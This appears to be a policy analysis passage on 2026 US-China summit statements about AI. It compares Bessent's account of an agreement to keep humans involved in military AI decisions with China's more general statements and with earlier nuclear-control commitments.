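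Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced more definite results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Nothing in the list concerns human control of military decisions. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that both governments had announced the incident channel and said the Chinese statement gave few details.

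On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

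| Meeting in 2026 | What a government said about AI | Where it said so |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The countries will begin a dialogue on AI | Bessent's remarks, which China's foreign ministry confirmed |
| Washington, September | They will hold the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Statements from both governments |
| Shenzhen, November | AI should always remain under human control | Chinese state media's account of Xi's remarks |
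| Shenzhen, November | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | Bessent's television interview |

China's version is more general. According to Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is Xi's own appeal, not a joint commitment, and it does not mention weapons or military decisions. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

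Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately. He had been right in May, when Beijing backed him up within days. But he presented the understanding as one of the trip's main achievements, and as Treasury secretary he does not write the rules for either military. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

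His version about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target in the middle of a battle, while his version about launching a "major military operation" might cover only the order to begin, and not what the machines did afterwards. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision, but the software has made most of it. The American military already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon could probably accept either version without changing anything.

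Even the stronger version would not affect most uses of language models. A model that summarises intelligence, drafts an order or recommends a plan does not launch an attack, and a person would normally sign the result. Bresnick and his co-authors describe the danger of inexperienced officers deferring to the software, which could happen even with full compliance.

An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. After Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, the White House said both leaders had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is easier to define than one covering thousands of smaller decisions, because nuclear orders are rare and come from top leaders. It is still hard to verify, as any agreement on conventional war would be, because a missile strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target.

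The Shenzhen understanding has not softened the rest of the competition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing. To bind either military, the text would have to define a "major" operation and state how much time and information a person must have before approving one.
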